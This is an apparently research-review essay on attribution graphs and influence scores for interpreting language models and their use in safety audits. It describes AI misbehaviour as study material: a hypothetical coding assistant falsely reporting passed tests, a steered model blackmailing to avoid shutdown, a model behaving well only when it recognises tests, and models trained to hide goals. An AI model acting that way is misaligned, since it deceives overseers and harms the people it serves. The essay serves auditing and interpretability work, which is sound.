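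The score leaves out the effect in the earlier suppression example, where A = 1, S = 2 and the output is A − S. Removing A raises the output by 1 because A activates the suppressor S.

| Edge | Signed value | Absolute value | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to S | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| A to output | +1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| S to output | −2 | 2 | 2/3 |

S has an influence of 2/3. A has an influence of 1/3 + (1 × 2/3) = 1, the highest possible score, so anyone who reads influence as support for the output will predict the wrong sign.

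A would score 1 however strong the suppressor is. If S = kA, the two routes have shares of 1/(1 + k) and k/(1 + k), which add up to 1. But removing A changes the output by k − 1, which can be positive or negative. The score measures how much of the output's input traces back to A, whether the routes reinforce or cancel each other.

The sign can still be recovered from the graph, because the individual edges keep their signs. A's direct edge alone gives the wrong sign here, since it is positive. A researcher has to multiply the signed weights along each path and add the results, which gives the correct slope of −1.

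Ignoring signs is reasonable when deciding which nodes to keep, since a strong suppressor matters as much as a strong supporter. The default procedure keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, which typically removes about nine nodes in ten. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the example, that would leave A's score at 1 and reduce the suppressor's to 0, so pruning would remove the suppressor even though it causes the unexpected sign.

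### Attention, errors and inactive features

A feature can have a large effect on the output and still receive a low score if it acts by changing where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Suppose a feature raises a head's attention to "Sally" from 0.1 to 0.9, and full attention would add 5 to the output. Removing the feature lowers the output by 4, but its influence score is zero if it affects the output in no other way.

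Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happened in their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had minimal influence in that graph. Their interventions also froze attention, so they couldn't have confirmed the suspicion. An ordinary ablation, which lets attention change, can therefore disagree with a graph that passed all of their tests.

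Error nodes cause a different problem. Tracing stops at them because they have no incoming edges. In one example graph, 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes instead of the prompt's words. With separate transcoders for each layer, the figure was 63%. In another case, the prompt was a malware request with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the model's refusal features.

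Inactive features don't appear in the graph, since an activation of zero makes every outgoing edge zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default on questions, and features for familiar names suppress them. Suppose K is a familiar-name feature, C = ReLU(1 − 2K) is a "can't answer" feature, and the output is 0.5K − 3C. When K = 1, C is inactive and the output is 0.5. The graph contains only the direct edge from K, so it predicts that removing K will lower the output by 0.5. But removing K activates C, and the output falls by 3.5, to −3.

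Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in either. This method works when a researcher already suspects what to compare. Averaging connections over many prompts can't replace it. For example, one of the averages Ameisen and colleagues use multiplies the weight between two features by a measure of how strongly they are active together. If one feature always keeps the other off, that measure is zero, so the averaged connection is also zero.

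Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but if the real model rebuilds the signal at each layer, interventions at middle layers may have effects that the graph doesn't predict.

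### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the residual streams at the two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

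score = sum over i and j of aᵢbⱼ(vᵢ · Wvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the attending and attended positions, the v's are the features' directions, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. The researchers also split each edge in the graph among the heads that carry it, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where selected heads compute their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of all heads for this. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough, and they attribute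 the difference to self-repair.

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend more strongly when the colour fits the object, and others when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No".

The extension covers a mechanism that the original graphs left out, but it has its own limitations. The researchers replaced transcoders with autoencoders at every layer, so edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the usual errors of gradient estimates return. The sum also explains a head's score for only one position, whereas the attention weight depends on the scores of all positions, so Kamath and colleagues still have to look for competition between positions by hand. Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers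 found features marking the correct answer but could not fully trace what had activated them.

### Influence that doesn't affect the choice

A feature may also rank low because most of the influence on an output is unrelated to why the model preferred that output to the alternatives. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" because the next word should be "accountant". They found features for the planned word that were active before the model wrote the article.

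Only a small share of the graph's influence passed through these planning features. Yet setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right, and multiplying them by five greatly improved performance on prompts where the models had failed. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. On prompts where the correct article was "a", both interventions had almost no effect, although about as many planning features were active as on the "an" prompts.

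According to Hanna and Ameisen, this happens because much of the influence passes through features that promote both "a" and "an". Suppose one feature adds 4 to the logit of each article, and a planning feature adds 1 to "an" alone. The general feature has 80% of the influence on "an", but removing it lowers both logits equally, so it doesn't change the choice between the articles. The difference between the logits comes entirely from the planning feature, which has the other 20%.

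Hanna and colleagues' library can produce a graph for the difference between the two logits, which would give the planning feature all the influence. By default, however, the library includes up to ten likely tokens. Averaging unsigned influence over them can give the same score to a feature that favours "an" over "a" and one that does the reverse.

When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, zeroing the planning features reduced performance less, and multiplying them hurt performance as often as it helped. Much of the effect therefore runs through intermediate features that promote one of the articles, so direct edges alone would not have captured it either.

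Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, found a similar pattern among whole paragraphs. They gave a model a system prompt of 12 paragraphs with different instructions, then asked eight questions that each called for one paragraph's instructions. The mathematics paragraph accounted for 6.2% of the attribution with a neutral question and only 7.0% with a multiplication question. The paragraph with the assistant's name accounted for 20.2% even with a neutral question. The relevant paragraph's share rose in all eight cases, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points, so the change from a neutral question is probably more informative than the raw ranking.

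### Interventions designed for the graph

Researchers can't simply subtract a cross-layer feature's contribution from each layer it writes to, because a change at one layer can carry through to later ones. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 unit of output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and in the real model layer 3 copies what layer 2 wrote. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 already removes the unit at layer 3, so subtracting 1 at layer 3 as well would remove that unit twice.

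Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate once what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold them at those values. Layers after the range then respond normally, except that their attention stays frozen. Changing the feature can't affect the MLP outputs inside the range any further, so the measured effect depends on where the range ends.

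This design makes direct edges nearly certain to pass, because with attention frozen, changing a source feature alters a target's input by the same multiplication that defined the edge. Agreement is guaranteed when the range ends at the target's layer. If A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word in the graph, inhibiting A will almost automatically weaken B. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the informative result is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely.

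Hanna and colleagues' library defaults to iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range after each change. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can accumulate as the method repeatedly converts activations to features and back. Ablating the same feature in the same graph may therefore give different results under the two methods.

Setting features to zero often changed the output too little to alter the model's prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues often set them to negative multiples of their normal activations instead. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, suppose a model gives an answer whenever its total support exceeds 2 units, and the known features supply 2 of 5 units while error nodes supply the rest. Setting the features to zero leaves 3 units, so the model still gives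 the answer. It stops giving the answer if the features are set to −1 times their normal activations, which leaves 1 unit.

Reversing a feature (multiplying it by −1) moves it twice as far as ablating it, so it should have twice the effect in a linear model. Multiplying by −5 moves it six times as far. In the "DAG" example, a feature that promotes words with "A" as the second letter had a clear effect only at that strength. Transcoder features are never negative in normal operation, so results from negative values are better evidence about the direction of a connection than about how much the feature contributed to the original answer.

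The researchers also usually altered groups of features with similar roles, called supernodes, instead of single features. Grouping makes sense because what looks like one function may be split among many narrow features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Six features with an influence of 0.05 each would all rank below a single feature with 0.1, although together they have three times its influence. But the researchers chose the groups by hand, and a successful intervention on a group doesn't validate the ranking of the features in it.

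The "DAG" experiments tested each group over several layer ranges, and the paper reports the range that lowered the correct token's logit most. The reported sizes are therefore the largest found, not typical values. This selection also weakens the evidence on sign, because if a group's true effect were zero and the measurements varied around zero, the largest fall could look like confirmation.

Chance is a poor explanation for the more specific results, though. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, inhibiting the features for a final digit of 6 weakened the later features for the answer's last digit but had little effect on those for its approximate size. The model answered 98, as if both final digits were 9. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for a final digit of 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified which pathway would change but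 did not fully predict the answer.

### How well influence predicts ablation

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the ranking more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Influence correlated best with this effect, then the strength of the direct edge to the output, then the feature's activation. This supports using influence to find features that affect the output, but KL divergence doesn't show the direction of their effect.

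Their figure of 0.72 comes from a separate test of how features affect one another. They ablated each feature from its own layer to two layers later, then recorded the relative change in the activation of every later feature in the graph. The rank correlation between influence and the size of this change averaged 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few feature pairs combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

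A correlation of 0.72 is good agreement for a score calculated without intervening, but it doesn't show how well influence predicts effects on the output. The correlation uses absolute values because influence has no sign, so it would be the same if every feature moved in the unexpected direction. Some of the pairs were also connected by direct edges that the intervention was almost certain to confirm. The test divides each change by the target's original activation, so it can't cover inactive features that an ablation switches on.

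Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, using the top 30 features in each graph, and report comparable agreement. They also used absolute values, so their result extends the finding to another kind of model but doesn't show whether the signs agree.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a test that took direction into account. They made the same intervention in the original model and in the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the replacement model's change had the ideal length, so most of the error at that layer comes from direction rather than size.

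Agreement worsened over later layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect this is because the frozen normalisation divisors can't grow to limit the effect of a change that enlarges the residual stream. Larger transcoders predicted directions slightly less accurately than smaller ones, and their errors in size grew more.

These results favour using graphs for short chains of features over long ones. They don't contradict the successful case studies, which mostly tested whether a chosen group of features moved later groups and the output in the expected direction. A prediction can pass that test even if it gets the full pattern of activations badly wrong.

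### Near-perfect signs on strong edges

Der and colleagues got much better results on signs. They trained autoencoders on a model's average activation over each conversation turn, so that one node represents a feature across the turn instead of at a single token. They also built graphs from two kinds of autoencoder that work on individual tokens. In all three cases, each edge was a gradient estimate of how a source feature affects a target feature in a later layer.

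They tested the graphs on 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For the 40 highest-weighted edges in each graph, they added a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, then measured the change in the target's value before its activation function. Across 36,000 interventions, the change had the same sign as the edge's weight nearly 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph.

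This is strong evidence that the gradients were calculated correctly and that the model responds almost linearly to small changes. But it is a much easier test than predicting how ablating a highly ranked feature will change the output. A small error is least likely to reverse the sign of a strong edge. A fixed nudge can be much smaller than the change from removing the feature, and measuring the target before its activation function leaves out the effect of the threshold. The test also stops at another feature, so it misses any suppression or self-repair between that feature and the output. If "highest-weighted" means the most positive edges, the test also left out suppressing connections.

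The sizes agreed less well than the signs, and agreement fell as conversations grew longer. Der and colleagues attribute the decline to nonlinear effects that gradients don't capture. Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing different quantities. An edge's weight includes the source's activation, but the nudge has the same length regardless. If two sources have the same gradient but activations of 1 and 10, their edges differ tenfold, while the nudge moves both targets equally. The weight is also an average over the tokens in the source turn, while the nudge's effect adds up over them. A fairer test of size would scale the nudge to the feature's activation.

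### The missing comparison with random features

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found no independent audit of how faithfully cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs describe a model. Audits of sparse autoencoders gave reason for caution, because autoencoders with output directions frozen at their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures.

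Shi and colleagues propose a similar control for graphs: comparing a trained transcoder with a random replacement that reconstructs activations equally well, with attention and errors treated the same way in both. If the trained features predicted new interventions better, that would support the graph's explanation. If they did no better, the graph's apparent success would have come from something other than the learned features. Ablating random features from a trained transcoder, as Hanna and Ameisen did, tests only whether the selected features matter more than others in the same graph.

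The survey also describes an Anthropic experiment from May 2026 that tested whether a graph's connections help predict steering. From each group of three to five features active on similar texts, a language model had to pick out the one that would steer a prompt. A score of 0 meant the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given to the language model | Average normalised rank of the correct feature |
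|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, which is some evidence that graphs contain causal information missing from the usual descriptions of features. But the experiment covered only ten groups, and even with all the information, the ranking was closer to chance than to perfect.

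## What attribution graphs can support in a safety audit

The connections in an attribution graph partly indicate which features will change a model's behaviour. A safety auditor has to turn that information into claims a developer can act on, and some claims need far more evidence than others.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that its tests passed when they failed. An auditor builds an attribution graph for one of these false reports, and the top-ranked feature is usually active on text about deception. The auditor might then make any of these claims:

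| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature contributed to this false report | Ablating it on this prompt, alone or with related features, makes the false report less likely relative to an honest one | No effect either way, or an effect in the opposite direction |
| Suppressing the feature will reduce false reports | The planned edit works at full strength on new prompts and leaves other abilities intact | The effect vanishes or reverses at that strength or on those prompts |
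| This is the only mechanism behind false reports | Disabling it eliminates them on varied prompts | A redundant copy, self-repair, or another mechanism on other prompts |
| The model has no mechanism for deceiving users | A search that would very probably have found one | Inactive features, error nodes, or a trigger missing from the prompts |

The graph comes closest to supporting the claim about contribution, because it describes the computation on that one prompt. But it isn't enough, since influence scores have no sign and a feature can promote the false and honest reports equally.

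The claim about suppression hardly depends on the graph, because trying the edit on new prompts answers the question directly.

To claim that only one mechanism produces false reports, the auditor has to disable it and check whether any false reports remain. If 300 runs produce none, the true rate on similar prompts is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would give 300 clean runs only about 5% of the time. But an ablation that stops the model from writing test reports at all would also give 300 clean runs, so the auditor has to check that the model still writes honest ones. The result doesn't cover other kinds of prompts.

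The claim that no harmful mechanism exists is much harder to support. If a mechanism is active on one prompt in 10,000, graphs for 100 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including an example. Auditors can improve those odds by choosing suspicious prompts, but they must guess what triggers the behaviour. Even with the right prompt, the important path may end at an error node.

### Acting on the wrong feature

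Reporting an inert feature as the cause of a model's behaviour does the most damage when a developer acts on the claim. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the same word of the prompt, had similar top-activating texts and promoted similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

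The second feature was connected to later features for the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So the feature affects some answers about green, but not the one about grass. A developer who made the same mistake with a deception feature might build a monitor around it and miss the feature that matters.

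Anthropic encountered this problem in an audit setting with several features related to desperation. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Steering up one of the features made it blackmail the person, while steering up the others had no effect. Only the effective feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

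The experiment supports the claim that steering the feature can lead the model to blackmail. It doesn't establish that the feature causes blackmail in ordinary use, because the model refused until the researchers intervened.

Auditors can also miss a redundant mechanism. Suppose feature A alone produces 60% of the coding assistant's false reports, feature B alone produces 10%, and either is enough to produce the remaining 30%. Ablating A eliminates 60% of the false reports and ablating B eliminates 10%, so B looks minor. But if the developer removes A and ignores B, 40% of the false reports remain. Ablating both together would have revealed the problem, because it eliminates all the false reports.

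The worst mistake is probably removing a feature that was suppressing unsafe behaviour, because this makes the model less safe. A feature that is active on deceptive text might help the model deceive, or it might help the model recognise and avoid deception. An auditor can't tell which from the feature's name or influence score.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a real case of suppression. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in response. When Anthropic's interpretability team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The team did this to expose the hidden behaviour, but a developer who removed the same direction for another reason could have released it by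 accident.

### OpenAI's study of misaligned answers

OpenAI researchers have used attribution to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour, though they ranked individual features instead of building graphs. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) began with a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled several answers to the same prompts and collected 35 pairs of one misaligned and one aligned answer. A second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

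Let d be a feature's direction, a the activation vector at one token of the prompt, and ā the average activation over a large set of prompts. Let g be the gradient of the loss, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. The score is

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The score estimates how much the loss would rise under mean ablation, so a positive score predicts that the ablation will make the answer less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the score over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's, and averaged the difference over all pairs. They kept the 100 features with the largest values, because their autoencoders typically have two million features, too many to ablate one by one.

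Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the prompt's activations are identical and only the gradients differ. A ranking based on those activations alone could not explain why the model gave one answer instead of the other. The researchers therefore based their comparison ranking on how much each feature's activation differed between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model, and again kept the top 100.

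They tested both lists by steering, subtracting each feature from the misaligned model or adding it to an aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and its features had a larger average effect. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that gradients select better features than activations do, and extends it to behaviour that safety teams care about. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because only the activation ranking used a second model.

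The figures don't show exactly how many of the selected features were no better than random ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot each effect against a band showing the typical range for random features, and report that "many" of the attribution features had an effect, but they give no count. Even a count would need careful interpretation, because if the band covers 95% of random features, about five in every hundred random features will fall outside it.

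Steering also differs from the intervention that the score predicts. The researchers say a plain gradient is best for finding features that could produce an answer, while attribution should find the features that did produce it. Adding a feature to an aligned model tests whether that feature could produce the answer. To test whether it did, they could have mean-ablated each of the 100 features on the original 35 pairs, which would have taken about 7,000 runs.

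A feature with a positive score can even oppose misalignment, because the score is a product and is also positive when both factors are negative. Suppose a feature's direction lowers the log-odds of the misaligned answer by 0.5 per unit, and on this prompt the activation along it is 2 units below average. Mean ablation raises the activation by 2 and lowers the log-odds by 1, so the score is +1 and the feature may enter the top 100. Subtracting this feature, as the researchers did to make the model safer, would make the misaligned answer more likely. Reporting the two factors separately would identify such features.

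The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both case studies. It was also the strongest of all the tested features at steering aligned models towards each behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The aligned model in the first study showed no misaligned behaviour before steering, so the 53% is presumably in percentage points. Because these are the largest effects among up to 200 features, repeating the experiment would probably give somewhat smaller ones.

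One feature ranked first for two apparently different problems, which is surprising and gives anyone trying to repair either model a useful lead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It promotes words like "outrage" and "screaming" and is most active on political argument, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and incendiary. It may not have caused the original bad answers, though. A grader could mark an incendiary answer as misaligned even if the fine-tuned model's usual fault was calm but dangerous advice. Checking whether ablating the feature removes the original kind of bad answer would help to settle this.

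### Interpretability in actual audits

In practice, auditors mostly use interpretability to find leads. Anthropic gave teams of human researchers a model with an inserted hidden goal and asked them to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later test in which an AI agent took on the same challenge with access to chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks. The agent found the hidden goal, but because it had several kinds of tools, its success doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

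Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured that contribution in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to confess it. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target. Tools that used the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession.

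This result is discouraging for feature lists, but it doesn't test attribution. The autoencoder tool listed the most active features on 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied.

Developers also report interpretability results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the tools the company tried in its alignment assessment, along with autoencoder features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations).

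A related tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in writing. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, auditors used it to trace Opus 4.6's unprompted replies in Russian to malformed training data. They also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They found such signs at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on ordinary deployment conversations, where any signs would be false alarms. The difference between 5% and 4% is small, but the finding is considerably more convincing because the rate also moved in the predicted direction when the researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic.

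The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify the causally important features. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes some of the features the tools found, which relate to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

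In a later card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Activations are relevant evidence for this claim because it is about what the model represents. Finding out whether the awareness encourages or restrains the actions requires an intervention with a stated sign.

Interpretability also contributes to broader safety arguments. METR, an independent evaluator, reports in its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) that one of the four general claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 relies on an alignment assessment that drew on simulated scenarios and interpretability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues from its alignment assessment that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely. This comes close to claiming that no harmful mechanism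 exists, although Anthropic claims only that one is improbable and combines the assessment with other arguments.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, they could not repeat any interventions. An outside reviewer in that position can judge an attribution result only from the tests the developer chose to document.

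### Graphs as leads and graphs as assurance

Attribution graphs are easiest to justify when auditors test the leads they produce. A lead may point to a behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and testing a wrong one takes up some of an auditor's time. In the desperation example, the connections suggested one candidate and steering confirmed it. On this view, occasional sign errors and missing paths are tolerable because the intervention will catch most of them.

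Even so, a source of leads should be better than the alternatives. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

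An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would be effective, changing the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, or ineffective, changing it by 15 or less. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools usually described both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never the relationship between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in just 0.6% of cases.

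Attribution graphs are supposed to supply that missing relationship, so this negative result may not apply to them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test graphs, and they excluded interventions because an intervention could have revealed the answer directly. Repeating the experiment with graphs would be a good test of whether they provide useful leads.

A graph that contains nothing alarming doesn't suggest a further test, so its value as assurance depends on how often the method would have found a harmful mechanism if one were there. Suppose an auditor thinks before the audit that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the method never raises false alarms. If the method finds 90% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.1%. If it finds 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls only to 4.5%.

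Neither AuditBench nor Karvonen and colleagues' study provides a detection rate for attribution graphs. Researchers could estimate one by planting known behaviours in models and counting how many the graphs reveal, although planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Until someone establishes such a rate, graphs that show no problems should count as only weak evidence that a model is safe.

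A plausible explanation can't make up for missing evidence. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field's problem with a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. They cite reports that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, produce plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific alternatives and state its uncertainty. Barez and colleagues also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

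The two best-known industry teams have moved towards more limited goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

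Attribution graphs are fairly well suited to finding the cause of an incident, because the question concerns a particular output and investigators can intervene on the same prompt. They are less suited to continuous monitoring. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Checking a ranking before relying on it

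An auditor who wants to use an attribution ranking as evidence could check it as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the exact intervention and the output measure before computing any scores. Set the smallest effect that will count as real.
2. Divide the prompts into two sets. Use one to choose features, groups and steering strengths, and keep the other for the final test.
3. Record a signed prediction for each top-ranked feature and for a random sample of other features that are about as active on the same prompts.
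4. Run the intervention on every feature in both samples, and report every result, including those with no effect.
5. Ablate groups of related features together, and do the same with random groups of equal size and similar activity.
6. If the claim concerns behaviour, apply the planned edit to the held-out prompts, generate full answers, and have graders assess them without knowing which edit produced them.

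Holding out some prompts guards against the inflation from reporting only the best result, as in the "DAG" experiments. Suppose an auditor tries ten steering strengths, none of which has a real effect, and the measurements vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The largest measured increase will average about 1.5 points, but a new measurement at that strength on the held-out prompts will average zero.

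If the random features change the output as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking is no better than random selection. The random features also give the auditor some chance of finding an important feature that the ranking missed, though a small sample will rarely include one if such features are scarce.

No single number describes how well a ranking agrees with the interventions, so the auditor should report several:

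| Measure | What it reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tested features with no real effect | Inert features near the top of the ranking | Direction, and features that matter only in groups |
| Sign agreement among the rest | Features that push the output the wrong way | Errors of size |
| Rank correlation, keeping the signs | Whether the order is right | Predictions that are all too large or too small |
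| Average absolute error | Whether the sizes are right | Serious errors on a few important features |
| Joint effect compared with the sum of single effects | Redundancy within the group | Backups outside the group |

Suppose an auditor tests 50 features with real effects, and the sign of the prediction is right for 44. The agreement is 44 ÷ 50 = 88%. To find the uncertainty, the auditor can use the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. With p = 0.88, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

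(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.918 ± 0.098) ÷ 1.077

which gives a range of about 76 to 94%. The signs are clearly better than coin flips, but the data are compatible with an error rate of nearly one in four.

The interval assumes the 50 tests are independent. If the auditor tested five features on each of ten prompts, a single unusual prompt could affect five results. With a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, the 50 tests carry about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 23 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 69 to 96%.

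A coin flip may also be the wrong comparison. If 42 of the 50 ablations made the behaviour less likely, someone who always predicted a decrease would have got 42 signs right without computing any attributions, only two fewer than the ranking's 44.

The number of features left out also matters. If the auditor tested 80 features and excluded 30 because they had no real effect, the predictions gave the correct direction of a real effect for only 44 of 80, or 55%. The six wrong signs also need to be examined individually, because if one belongs to the feature that the developer plans to remove, the edit could make the model more dangerous despite the 88% agreement.
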